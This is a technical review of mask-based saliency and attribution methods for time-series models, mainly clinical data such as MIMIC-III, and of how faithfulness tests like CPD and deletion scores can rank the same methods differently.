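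Dynamask's precision on the State data remains uncertain, since 0.88, 0.711 and 0.335 are all published results for nominally the same method. An analyst can test an installation on a small problem with a known answer, such as the sum-of-squares formula. If the precision is close to the share of readings that are relevant, the search has failed, and the analyst should run it for longer before trusting an importance map for a real patient.

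Clinical researchers need such checks because their data don't include the correct feature importances. Martínez-Agüero, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance*, predicted drug-resistant infections from the records of 3,470 intensive-care patients at a hospital near Madrid. They used feature selection and several interpretation methods to identify important variables, then retrained models on them. Good performance after retraining shows that the selected variables carry information about resistance, but not that the original network relied on them.

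## Mask methods that learn the replacement values

Dynamask replaces a masked reading with an average of nearby readings, which can turn an ordinary stretch of a series into an abnormal one. Suppose a series has a spike every third step, with heights of 6, 6, 6 and 9 and zeros in between. A model measures irregularity by subtracting the shortest spike from the tallest, so it outputs 3. The table shows the output after the analyst replaces one spike, either with the average of the spike and its immediate neighbours or with 6, the usual height.

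| Replaced spike | Average of neighbours | Usual height |
|---|---|---|
| Third (6) | Becomes 2, output 9 − 2 = 7, a change of +4 | Stays 6, no change |
| Last (9) | Becomes 4.5, output 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, a change of −1.5 | Becomes 6, output 0, a change of −3 |

Averaging makes the ordinary third spike look more important than the unusual last one. Enguehard raised this objection to fixed replacements in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*. A regular spike is probably unimportant, but smoothing it away creates an irregularity that the model may respond to. The objection depends on defining importance as departure from the expected pattern. The output does depend on the third spike being about as tall as the others, so the first column is partly right, but it doesn't show why this series is unusual.

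### Extrmask

Enguehard's method, Extrmask, uses a recurrent network to produce a replacement r(t, i) for every reading:

altered reading = m(t, i) × x(t, i) + (1 − m(t, i)) × r(t, i)

The network reads the whole series forwards and backwards. It can learn to imitate Dynamask's averages, but it can also reproduce a spike that occurs elsewhere in the series. Gradient descent adjusts the mask and the network together to minimise

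λ₁ × Σ |m(t, i)| + λ₂ × Σ |r(t, i)| + error

- *The mask term* keeps the mask small. It takes the place of Dynamask's area target, so the analyst fits one mask instead of one for each of several areas.
- *The replacement term* pulls the replacements towards zero.
- *The error term* compares the model's output on the altered series with its original output, as in Dynamask's preservation mode.

Without the replacement term, the search could set every mask value to 0 and train the network to copy its input. The altered series would then equal the original, so the error would be as low as possible, but the map would mark every reading as unimportant.

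The replacement term only partly prevents this. Enguehard set both weights to 1, and the results depend strongly on that choice. To pass a rescaled reading of 0.5 to the model unchanged, the search can raise its mask value to 1, which adds 1 to the loss, or leave the mask value at 0 and have the network output 0.5, which adds only 0.5. For a reading of 2, raising the mask value adds less to the loss than copying the reading through the network. If the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, copying adds less for about two thirds of them. The model could therefore rely on one of these readings while the map gives it a score of 0. This may be less common in practice, because the network has to learn which readings to copy.

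This risk is lower for the generators in FIT and WinIT because they learn to forecast readings without access to the model's output. Extrmask trains its network to preserve that output, which favours replacements that contain the missing information.

On the State data, Extrmask reached an AUP of 0.885 and an AUR of 0.781. LIME and Integrated Gradients had slightly higher precision but much lower recall. Enguehard also tried a deletion mode, which looks for readings whose removal brings the output close to the output for an all-zero series. Its AUP was 0.346, about the same as selecting every reading.

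On MIMIC-III, replacing the 20% of readings that Extrmask ranked highest with zeros left 94.3% of predictions unchanged, compared with at least 96.8% for the older methods. Extrmask's scores were highest in the last hours of the record. A separate check supported this result, as masking the last 12 hours made the model predict survival for every patient it had predicted would die. But these mask methods score poorly in tests that remove readings one at a time and add up the changes.

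### Plain zeros do almost as well

Enguehard also tested a version without the replacement network, which sets masked readings to zero. The table shows the results on MIMIC-III after removing the top 20% of readings. A lower share of unchanged predictions and a higher cross-entropy mean the removal had a larger effect.

| Method | Unchanged, removed readings averaged | Cross-entropy | Unchanged, removed readings set to zero | Cross-entropy |
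|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 99.0% | 0.097 | 97.5% | 0.106 |
| Mask with plain zeros | 98.1% | 0.116 | 95.1% | 0.305 |
| Extrmask, two-way network | 98.1% | 0.118 | 94.3% | 0.318 |
| Extrmask, forward-only network | 98.0% | 0.122 | 94.3% | 0.344 |

(The published table for the ablation with zeros appears to swap two column headings. The cross-entropy figures here match the main results.)

In the test with zeros, Extrmask raised the cross-entropy by 0.212 over Dynamask, and using zeros instead of learned replacements achieved 0.199 of that, or 94%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't come from learning the replacements. Enguehard attributes it to the weakness that Dynamask showed with a constant heart rate of 120. Many measurements barely change during a patient's stay, so replacing them with the patient's own average hardly alters them, whereas a zero in the rescaled data stands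 for the average over all patients. The version with zeros also drops Dynamask's area target and jump penalty, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement value.

The forward-only network did slightly better than the two-way one, so access to later hours didn't help. Enguehard's two datasets were not built around repeating patterns, so the experiments don't show whether learned replacements help with regular spikes, the case that motivated them.

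### ContraLSP

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, object that blurred and learned replacements often stay close to the original readings and so still carry information about the class. This problem is called label leakage. Their method, ContraLSP, instead pushes the replacements for one series towards those of dissimilar series:

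1. A network produces a replacement series for each series in the dataset.
2. The algorithm splits the replacement series into two clusters by similarity, without using class labels.
3. For each replacement series, it computes the average distance D(own) to the nearest members of its own cluster and the average distance D(other) to random members of the other cluster.
4. It adds max(0, D(other) − D(own) − 1) to the loss, plus a penalty on the size of the replacements.

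If D(other) is 5 and D(own) is 2, the first part of the loss is 2, and training moves the replacement towards the other cluster. The stated aim is for the replacement to end up closer to the other cluster than to its own by a margin. The printed formula is weaker, because it is already zero when the other cluster is up to 1 unit farther away than the replacement's own. Enforcing the margin would require adding 1 instead of subtracting it.

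If the clusters correspond to patients who die and patients who survive, a dying patient's masked readings start to look like a survivor's. Masking a reading that supports the prediction then moves the output away from its original value, so the mask has to keep that reading. But the clusters could instead separate older patients from younger ones, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that replacements produced without labels may not be strong enough to act as counterexamples.

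A replacement from the other class isn't neutral either, because an unremarkable reading can score highly when its replacement is abnormal. In the price-peak example, replacing an ordinary price with 13 left the real peak of 12 with no credit.

ContraLSP also changes the mask by giving each reading a *gate*, whose value is a learned number plus random noise, clipped to between 0 and 1. The penalty is the probability that the gate is above 0. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, that probability is 50% for a gate centred at 0 and 97.7% for one centred at 1. The noise makes intermediate values unreliable during training, which favours gates that are clearly open or closed. A second network, the trend function, adjusts the gates according to the shape of the series and makes the mask smoother over time. The analyst removes the noise after training.

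The table compares ContraLSP with versions that lack one or both of its main parts. Each cell gives AUP first and AUR second.

| Method | Switch-Feature | State |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 0.98 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.81 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 0.97 / 0.79 | 0.88 / 0.80 |
| Without the trend function | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.77 / 0.80 |
| Without both | 0.92 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.74 |
| Extrmask | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.77 |
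| Dynamask | 0.35 / 0.77 | 0.36 / 0.79 |

Liu and colleagues attribute ContraLSP's lead to the contrastive replacements, but removing the contrastive loss lowers each score by at most 0.02. Removing the trend function lowers AUP by 0.13 on the State data. These results show that smoother gates help when the relevant feature stays the same for a while. They don't show whether the contrastive loss reduces label leakage, because neither measure detects it. Dynamask's AUP of 0.36 on the State data is close to the 0.335 from the 2025 rerun.

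ContraLSP was clearly better than Extrmask on the sum-of-squares formula when only a few time steps mattered, with an AUR of 0.97 against 0.88. When two groups of series followed different formulas, its AUR was 0.94 against 0.83. On MIMIC-III, replacing the 20% of readings that ContraLSP ranked highest with zeros left 92.8% of predictions unchanged, against 94.3% for Extrmask. This difference is less certain because ContraLSP's standard deviation over five repetitions was 2 percentage points.

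### TimeX

Extrmask and ContraLSP have to search for a new mask for each new series. Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, introduced TimeX, which trains one explainer on the whole dataset:

1. A generator network reads a series and outputs, for each reading, a probability of keeping it. These probabilities are the saliency map.
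2. The algorithm draws a mask of zeros and ones from the probabilities. It hides the dropped readings from the network's attention or, where that isn't possible, replaces them with random draws based on the feature's average and variance at that time step.
3. The masked series goes into a *surrogate*, a copy of the original model that continues to train on masked series.
4. Training adjusts the generator and the surrogate so that the surrogate behaves like the original model.

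Queen and colleagues use a surrogate because the original model was not trained on masked series and may behave unpredictably on them. To keep the two models similar, they compare how similar each model's internal representations of a pair of series are. If the original model gives two heartbeats a similarity of 0.9 and the surrogate gives their masked versions 0.4, the pair adds (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25 to the loss. A second term does the same with the predicted class probabilities. As printed, this term also compares only pairs, so the loss would not penalize a surrogate that consistently swapped two classes. Such a swap is unlikely because the surrogate starts from the original model's weights.

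The masks contain only zeros and ones because a partial mask, with values between 0 and 1, can preserve a pattern while ranking the readings' importance in the wrong order. Suppose a model checks whether reading A is the largest, where A is 10 and B is 4. If the replacement value is zero, mask values of 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B change the readings to 5 and 3.6. A is still the largest, but the map marks B as more important. This error can occur in Dynamask and Extrmask because they use partial masks, although Dynamask's area term pushes the values towards 0 or 1.

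TimeX also penalises the KL divergence (the measure FIT uses) between each reading's keep-probability p and a target r. Queen and colleagues set r to 0.5, so the penalty is 0 at p = 0.5 and 0.37 at both 0.1 and 0.9. It therefore pulls every p towards 0.5 and favours neither small masks nor masks with probabilities near 0 or 1, though p can rise above 0.5 for readings that the prediction needs. The resulting ranking can still be good, but a score of 0.5 may mean that a reading has no effect.

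### How a map can describe the surrogate

The main risk with TimeX is that the map describes the surrogate instead of the original model. *TimeX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this could happen. Each series consists of random values of +1 and −1, and the label is 1 if the fifth value is +1 and 0 otherwise. A good map marks the fifth value. But the generator could learn to keep a −1 when the label is 1 and a +1 when the label is 0, so that the kept value reveals the label wherever it is in the series. A surrogate trained alongside the generator can learn this code and match the original model's predictions, even though the map marks irrelevant values. The example shows that this failure is possible, but not that it occurs in TimeX.

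Their method, TimeX++, keeps the original model fixed, so the model can't learn a code. As in TimeX, a generator outputs keep-probabilities and a mask. A second network then takes the mask and the series and produces a complete new series, which goes into the original model. Besides the penalties on the mask, the loss has three terms:

- The model's output on the new series should match its output on the original.
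- The new series should follow the same overall distribution as the real data.
- The new series should stay close to a reference, in which the kept readings are unchanged and random draws fill the other places.

The mask penalty uses the same target of 0.5. Liu and colleagues say it makes the mask almost deterministic, but their derivation has a sign error, and the published penalty is lowest when every probability is 0.5.

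TimeX++ performs better in tests where the relevant readings are known. The table gives AUPRC for a transformer model on four artificial datasets and on ECG recordings. In the ECG recordings, the readings marked as relevant are the QRS spike of each heartbeat.

| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.947 | 0.660 |
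| TimeX | 0.832 | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.472 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.752 | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.869 | 0.418 |
| Dynamask | 0.220 | 0.442 | 0.314 | 0.139 | 0.328 |

The ranking of methods changes with the model's architecture. When the model was an LSTM, TimeX fell to 0.130 on SeqComb-MV and TimeX++ to 0.405. When it was a convolutional network, Integrated Gradients beat TimeX++ on FreqShapes, 0.991 to 0.913.

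### What the TimeX++ ablation reveals

Information can also leak through the second network in TimeX++. It receives the whole series, including the readings that the mask drops, so it could rebuild them in the new series. Only the reference term limits this. The table shows how removing parts of the loss changes AUPRC. The results come from Liu and colleagues and, for the two artificial datasets, a later paper on the same method.

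| Version of TimeX++ | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.891 | 0.759 | 0.660 |
| Without the reference term | 0.194 | 0.069 | 0.152 |
| Without the output term | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.621 |

Without the reference term, the maps become nearly useless on all three datasets, as we would expect if the second network passed the information to the model and made the mask unnecessary.

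The ECG result in the last row is more surprising, because the maps still reach 0.621 without the output term, well above TimeX and Integrated Gradients, even though none of the remaining printed terms involves the model being explained. The generator can find the QRS spike from the recordings alone, so a high score on this dataset shows that a method finds heartbeats but doesn't show that it finds what the model uses. On the two artificial datasets, the score falls sharply without the output term, so those results are much better evidence that the maps depend on the model.

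Liu and colleagues also measured how closely the new series resemble real ones. On SeqComb-UV, the KL divergence from the real data was 0.060 for TimeX++, compared with 0.325 when they filled the gaps with averages. By another distance measure, MMD, random draws were closer to the real data than TimeX++ was, at 0.009 against 0.078.

### The 2026 framework and counterfactuals

In August 2026, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, extended TimeX++ to counterfactuals. A counterfactual is an altered series that makes the model predict a different, chosen class. Searching for one freely tends to produce meaningless noise that happens to fool the model. Their version therefore changes only the readings that a mask selects:

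new series = X + M × E

M is the mask, and E is a table of changes produced by a trained network. During training, the method also adds variation based on a random series from the target class, and a penalty limits how much this variation alters readings outside the mask. The analyst drops the variation when explaining a new series, so readings outside the mask stay unchanged.

On recordings used to detect epileptic seizures, the method changed 14% of the readings and produced the target class in 94.6% of cases. CoMTE, which copies stretches from other series, always produced the target class but changed 99.6% of the readings. On ECG data, the method changed only 8.4% of the readings and produced the target class in 84.8% of cases. It changed those readings a lot, though, so its average squared distance from the original was 0.767, against 0.380 for CoMTE. A cardiologist may find a few large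 edits no more natural than many small ones.

Zheng and colleagues argue that counterfactuals causally verify the importance map, because changing the marked readings changes the prediction. But they train with a target r of 0.5 for importance maps and 0.1 for counterfactuals, so the two masks may differ. A successful counterfactual shows that its own mask selects readings that can change the prediction, but it is weak evidence that the importance map is right. The paper's attribution results also match those from 2024 to three decimal places, so they aren't an independent replication.

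### CGS-Mask

*CGS-Mask* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm to search for masks, without learning replacement values or an explainer. Each mask consists of *strips*, which are runs of consecutive hours within one feature, and every reading is either selected or not. The algorithm starts with a population of random masks, combines good ones, replaces some strips and shifts others in time. It scores a mask by how much the model's output changes when fixed averages replace the selected readings, as in Dynamask's deletion mode.

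Because the replacements are fixed, they can't leak information to the model, but the objection about regular spikes applies in full. On the sum-of-squares formula with few relevant time steps, CGS-Mask had an AUR of 0.82, against 0.63 for Dynamask. Lu and colleagues also surveyed 254 people aged 5 to 83. Participants correctly answered 85.4% of questions about which feature mattered when using a strip mask, and 40.6% when using numerical maps. They took about 6 seconds with the strip mask and 19 with the maps. Strip masks are therefore easier to read, but they help a doctor only if they are also correct.

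### Cost and access to the model

The methods divide the work between individual series and the dataset in different ways.

| Method | Fitted for each series | Trained across many series | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | Mask | Replacement network, if the analyst explains many series together | Gradients |
| ContraLSP | Gates | Replacement and trend networks | Gradients |
| TimeX | Nothing | Generator and surrogate | Weights and internal representations |
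| TimeX++ | Nothing | Generator and second network | Gradients |
| CGS-Mask | Strips | Nothing | Outputs only |

Liu and colleagues say that TimeX++ treats the model as a black box. The method does not need to copy or retrain the model, but the training procedure in the paper passes gradients through it. An analyst who can only query a model for predictions could use CGS-Mask but not TimeX++ as published.

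Training an explainer takes time, but it makes later explanations faster. Zheng and colleagues report 3 to 15 minutes of training per data split, after which each map takes one pass through the generator. On three real datasets, Dynamask took about 650 to 4,150 times as long as TimeX++ to explain the test series, and Integrated Gradients took 32 to 136 times as long. Counterfactuals need more training, in proportion to the number of classes. TimeX must train a copy of the model as well as the generator, which Queen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation for large models.

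A trained explainer can also fail on series unlike its training data, such as records from a hospital with different equipment. Methods that search for a new mask each time check it against the model's output on the new series, but TimeX and TimeX++ produce a map without this check. *TimeSAE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, argues that most existing explainers do not generalise outside their training data. An analyst can test a map by replacing the readings it leaves out and comparing the model's new output with the original. This takes only a few extra model runs per patient, though the result again depends on the replacement values.

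## Testing whether the maps are faithful to the model

Most evidence on whether saliency maps are faithful comes from ground-truth tests on artificial data and deletion tests on real data. Both tests depend on assumptions that can fail, and they can rank the same methods in opposite orders.

### What each test assumes

A ground-truth test assumes that the trained model uses the readings that generated the label, but Jang and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this. The answer key can also leave out readings that carry information about the label. *AnchorMoE* (2026), which presents an interpretable classifier, tests maps on artificial series of 128 steps and four channels, in which short patterns determine the class. One of its datasets also has a weak offset along the whole last channel that depends on the class, but the answer key does not mark it. If a network learned to use the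 offset, an accurate map of that network would lose points for showing it.

Ground-truth tests have the advantage of needing no replacement value. For this reason, *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) backs up its results on real data with a test in which the important inputs are planted and therefore known. It notes that tests on real data inherit "protocol judgment calls".

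A deletion test works on real data and measures the model's own behaviour, but the altered series are off-distribution, so a change in the prediction may not reflect lost information. Some studies measure the fall in accuracy against the true labels, which can give a faithful map a poor score. For example, if a mortality model relies on a quirk of the records that often misleads it, removing the quirk would make the model more accurate. Comparing the new prediction with the original one avoids this problem.

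Researchers have tried several remedies for the strange inputs:

- *Retraining.* In *AnchorMoE*, a separate network trains again on series that keep only the top-scored 20% of time steps, and its accuracy becomes the map's score. The altered series are no longer unusual for this network, but it is not the model under explanation. If lactate and blood pressure carry the same information and the original model uses only lactate, a map that marks blood pressure would score just as well.
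- *Realistic replacements.* *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, recounts how image researchers moved from fixed replacement values to in-distribution ones after finding that fixed values could distort the results. It adds that scores also depend on how large a region the test removes at a time, and on whether it tracks the predicted class or the true one.
- *Measuring the strangeness.* Zheng and colleagues estimate the probability density of the real data and check how likely each altered series is under it. For tables of 1,488 readings, any such estimate will be rough.

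The replacement value used in the test can also favour one setting of a method over another. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* compared SHAP maps computed by replacing absent readings with zeros and with averages. Its evaluation measures mostly agreed, but in a few cases one measure ranked averages above zeros while the others did the reverse.

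### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two measures summarise a deletion test when the map has selected a set R of readings. Let s be the probability the model gives to the class it originally predicted.

Comprehensiveness = s(X) − s(X without R)

Sufficiency = s(X) − s(only R)

High comprehensiveness means that removing R weakens the prediction. Low sufficiency means that R alone supports the prediction about as well as the whole series does. These measures correspond to the deletion and preservation modes of mask learning, and like those modes they can favor different maps. Suppose a model adds 0.6 to the risk if the heart rate exceeds 100 at hour 3 or hour 4, and 0.3 if lactate is high. Both heart rates exceed 100 and lactate is high, so the risk is 0.9. One map selects the heart rate at hour 3 and another selects lactate.

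| Selected reading | Risk without it | Comprehensiveness | Risk with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate at hour 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Lactate | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Lactate scores higher on comprehensiveness and heart rate scores higher on sufficiency, and both measures describe the model correctly. A doctor who suspects a contaminated lactate sample needs comprehensiveness, because it shows how much of the predicted risk depends on that sample.

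*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible between any two of three common measures. The third measure, *infidelity*, treats the scores as slopes. It changes the readings by random amounts, predicts the change in output from the scores, and averages the squared error. For the model that subtracts hour 2 from hour 3, the signed scores 0, −1, 1 and 0 correctly predict no change when both hours fall by 10. The unsigned scores 0, 1, 1 and 0 predict a change of 20, for a squared error of 400. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency cannot distinguish these maps, because both maps select hours 2 and 3.

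Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the term "faithful" leaves three choices open: what the scores are supposed to show about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to testing that, and how to combine the results. They argue that the analyst has to justify these choices by the purpose of the explanation. DAG-faithfulness, a criterion based on the dependence relations in the data, reflects yet another set of choices. Differences in these choices would also help explain why, as Sarpong and Commey note, studies on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

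### When the removed readings cancel

Jang and colleagues identified a flaw in tests that remove many readings at once, which is that positive and negative contributions can cancel out. Suppose four readings contribute +0.3, −0.3, +0.05 and +0.05 to a model's output, and the contributions add up. A good map ranks the first two highest, but removing them together leaves the output unchanged. Removing the last two, which a poor map ranks highest, changes it by 0.1, so the test favors the poor map.

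| Test | Good map | Poor map |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top two together | 0 | 0.10 |
| Remove the top two one at a time and add up the changes | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.60 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 |
| Remove the bottom two one at a time and add up the changes | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.60 |

In the first row, the two large contributions cancel, so the poor map wins. The other rows show the remedy that Jang and colleagues propose. *Cumulative prediction difference* (CPD) removes the K readings with the largest absolute scores one at a time:

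CPD = Σ ‖F(X↑k) − F(X↑k+1)‖₁, for k = 0 to K − 1

Here X↑k is the series after the first k removals, F gives the probabilities of all classes, and the double bars add up their absolute changes. *Cumulative prediction preservation* (CPP) uses the same sum but removes the readings with the smallest absolute scores first:

CPP = Σ ‖F(X↓k) − F(X↓k+1)‖₁, for k = 0 to K − 1

A good map has a high CPD and a low CPP. For a yes-or-no outcome, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" change by the same amount, so a CPD of 0.34 means the predicted risk moved by 0.17 in total.

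Cancelling also affects which readings mask methods choose. If a preservation mask can keep two of the four readings, the best choice is the two with small effects, because they reproduce the output of 0.10 exactly. The mask therefore drops the two readings with the largest effects.

### Integrated Gradients against learned masks

Jang and colleagues applied both kinds of measure to the MIMIC-III mortality task, using a GRU and replacing removed readings with zeros. The CPD column uses the top 50 readings. The other columns use the top 20%, about 300 readings, which are removed all at once or, for sufficiency, all kept.

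| Method | CPD | Predictions unchanged | Cross-entropy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 97.5% | 0.136 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 97.4% | 0.132 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GradSHAP | 0.327 | 97.5% | 0.136 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 93.2% | 0.485 | 0.234 | −0.084 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 97.4% | 0.131 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 92.1% | 0.301 | 0.127 | −0.071 |

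Extrmask and ContraLSP are the top two methods on every older measure except cross-entropy, where DeepLIFT (0.374) ranks between them. On CPD, however, Integrated Gradients scores well above Extrmask, and ContraLSP has the lowest score of all fourteen methods.

The figures for Integrated Gradients fit the cancelling explanation. Removing its top 100 readings moved the risk by 0.23 in total, yet removing its top 300 together lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001 on average. That average may also be small partly because confidence rose for some patients and fell for others.

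ContraLSP's top 100 readings moved the risk by 0.014 in total, while its top 300 lowered the model's confidence by 0.127, so nearly all of the effect must come from readings it ranked below the first 100. Its gates push scores towards 0 or 1, so many selected readings probably tie for first place and their order is arbitrary. An arbitrary order greatly lowers CPD, but an analyst who only wants to know which 300 readings jointly support a prediction may not care. The measures disagreed more when the model was a convolutional network. Removing ContraLSP's top 20% changed 42% of the predictions, far more than any other method, yet its CPD was again the lowest, at 0.132 against 0.925 for Integrated Gradients.

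The negative sufficiency scores show a weakness in the older measure. The model was more confident in its prediction when given only the readings Extrmask selected than when given the full record. Because lower scores count as better, Extrmask scores better than a map whose readings reproduce the original prediction exactly.

Choosing readings by sign can also produce a good result on the older measures. The signed Integrated Gradients ranking left 85.5% of predictions unchanged, a better result than Extrmask's 93.0%. Its CPD was 0.248, lower than the 0.342 for absolute scores but above Extrmask's. Removing only readings that push the prediction in one direction keeps their effects from cancelling out, so mask methods may do well on the older measures partly because they select readings that agree in direction. In the CPP test, readings that the mask methods had scored low still moved the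 predictions considerably, which suggests that these methods missed influential readings.

*TimeSliver* (2026) deals with cancelling by scoring supporting and opposing time steps separately. In its test on brain recordings, masking the steps with the most negative scores raised the model's output for the predicted class by 0.26 on average, 60% more than with the next best method. This shows whether each group of steps raises or lowers the output, which CPD ignores.

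### How far to trust the cumulative measures

CPD adds up the changes in the prediction as readings are removed, so an order that moves the prediction back and forth can raise the score. Suppose the risk is 0.5 plus the contributions of four readings, cut off at 0 and 1. Two readings contribute +1 and two contribute −1. If the analyst removes both positive readings and then both negative ones, the risk goes from 0.5 to 0, stays there for two steps and returns to 0.5, for a total movement of 1. If the analyst alternates between positive and negative, the risk goes 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, for a total of 2. All four readings have the same absolute score, so both orders are valid rankings of the same map. Jang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask users not to use signs when ordering readings, but this works only if researchers comply.

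Noise also raises CPD, because the changes never cancel. If each of 50 removals moved the risk by an extra 0.003 only because the input had become unusual, the score would rise by 0.30, almost as much as Integrated Gradients' total. A random ranking would show how large this effect is, but the comparison does not include one. ContraLSP's score of 0.013 suggests that removals do not always cause much noise.

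Replacing readings with zeros also favours some methods. Integrated Gradients and TIMING both start their paths from zero, so the test uses the same value that they used to compute their scores. Jang and colleagues repeated the test with averages instead of zeros, removing 10% of the readings.

| Method | MIMIC-III, zeros | MIMIC-III, averages | Boiler, zeros | Boiler, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
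| TIMING | 0.597 | 0.250 | 1.578 | 1.259 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.549 | 0.243 | 0.752 | 0.759 |
| GradSHAP | 0.522 | 0.250 | 0.747 | 0.752 |
| Extrmask | 0.305 | 0.154 | 0.400 | 0.338 |
| ContraLSP | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.496 | 0.408 |

On MIMIC-III, TIMING's lead over GradSHAP disappears when values are replaced with averages instead of zeros. The gap between the gradient methods and the mask methods shrinks but remains. Integrated Gradients drops from 1.8 to 1.6 times Extrmask's score, so zero replacement explains only part of the gap. On Boiler, a set of simulated sensor records for detecting faulty valves, TIMING leads clearly under both rules. Two of the other four datasets, Wafer and Freezer, provide no independent check because their archive rescales every series to an average of zero. This makes the two rules the same, and the scores match to three decimals.

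The mask methods may also have scored lower because their searches found poor masks. On the State data, Extrmask's recall was 0.781 in Enguehard's original experiments and 0.012 in this comparison. A low CPD from such a run is weak evidence about the method itself.

Finally, a researcher can optimise for CPD directly. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark that sets research tasks for AI agents, included the problem that TIMING addresses. One agent achieved a higher CPD than TIMING without having seen it. Through trial and guided search, it found a version of Integrated Gradients that explains the margin between the predicted class and the next-highest-scoring class, and filters aggressively for positive scores. The higher CPD shows that the method suits the measure, but not necessarily that it describes the network better.

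### Ground truth against CPD on Switch-Feature

The Switch-Feature data allow both kinds of test on the same maps. At each step, Jang and colleagues marked as relevant the feature that determines the label in the current hidden state. For CPD, they removed 10% of the readings.

| Method | CPD | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.434 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.196 | 0.918 | 0.433 |
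| LIME | 0.195 | 0.949 | 0.391 |
| Extrmask | 0.174 | 0.978 | 0.745 |
| ContraLSP | 0.158 | 0.970 | 0.851 |
| FIT | 0.106 | 0.522 | 0.437 |
| Dynamask | 0.069 | 0.362 | 0.754 |

Extrmask and ContraLSP are the best at identifying the features known to be important, but they score worse than the gradient methods and LIME on CPD. Jang and colleagues take this to mean that the two mask methods recover the labelling rule but describe the model less faithfully.

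The rankings make the disagreement look larger than it is. Most of the mask methods' advantage is in AUR, which rewards evenly high scores. In precision, the top five methods lie between 0.918 and 0.978. FIT and Dynamask are the two worst methods on both CPD and precision, but the two tests can't determine which of the good maps is best.

### Results that depend on the predicted class

Averaging a test's results over all series can hide that the test works for only one class. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on four benchmark datasets of single-feature series. They scored five attribution methods using six replacement rules, and also using nine constants from −2 to 2, with up to 300 test series per class.

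Their measure, the *degradation score*, removes readings in steps of 2% until half are gone, once from the most important downwards and once from the least important upwards:

DS = average over the steps of [p(least important removed) − p(most important removed)]

where p is the probability of the predicted class. A score of 0 means that the order made no difference. They then subtract half the gap between the two classes' average scores. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the plain average is 0.5 and the adjusted score is 0. With two equally large classes, the adjusted score is simply the score of the worse class.

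On the FordA dataset, with InceptionTime and zeros as the replacement, occlusion scored 0.205, the highest of the five methods. Its adjusted score was −0.001, so its average score was about 0.41 for one class and zero for the other. Adjustment also lowered the Integrated Gradients score, from 0.173 to 0.000. Scores fell less on the seven-class ElectricDevices dataset. For occlusion on ResNet, for example, the score fell from 0.271 to 0.226, though averaging over many pairs of classes may understate the differences between classes.

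Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate certain replacement values with one class. If a network treats flat stretches of zeros as typical of class 0, zeroing the readings of a class 0 series does not change the prediction, however good the map is. The results with constants support this explanation, since 0.5 often worked best on FordA and FordB, while most negative constants gave negative adjusted scores.

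The MIMIC-III task probably has the same problem. Most patients survive, so a record with its readings replaced by averages or zeros looks more like a survivor's. This fits Enguehard's finding that masking the last 12 hours turned every predicted death into a predicted survival. A deletion test can easily change a predicted death but is unlikely to turn a predicted survival into a predicted death. Separate figures for predicted deaths and predicted survivals would show how much this affects the results.

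The class differences in the first study could have come from the maps themselves, because no one knew which time steps were actually important. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, therefore built eight artificial datasets. Each series has 150 steps of noise with a level shift, pulse, sine wave or rising trend at a random position. Both classes contain the same pattern, but in class 1 it is either twice as strong or twice as long. The researchers computed maps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, and evaluated them using both the known pattern positions and the degradation score.

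The maps matched the known positions better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the deletion test favoured class 0 in six. For example, for occlusion on ResNet with sine waves of different strengths, the match with the known positions was 0.308 for class 0 and 0.681 for class 1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The deletion test gave the opposite order, with degradation scores of 0.561 for class 0 and 0.231 for class 1 when deleted values were replaced with zeros. For individual series, the rank correlation between the two tests ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, depending on the dataset and class.

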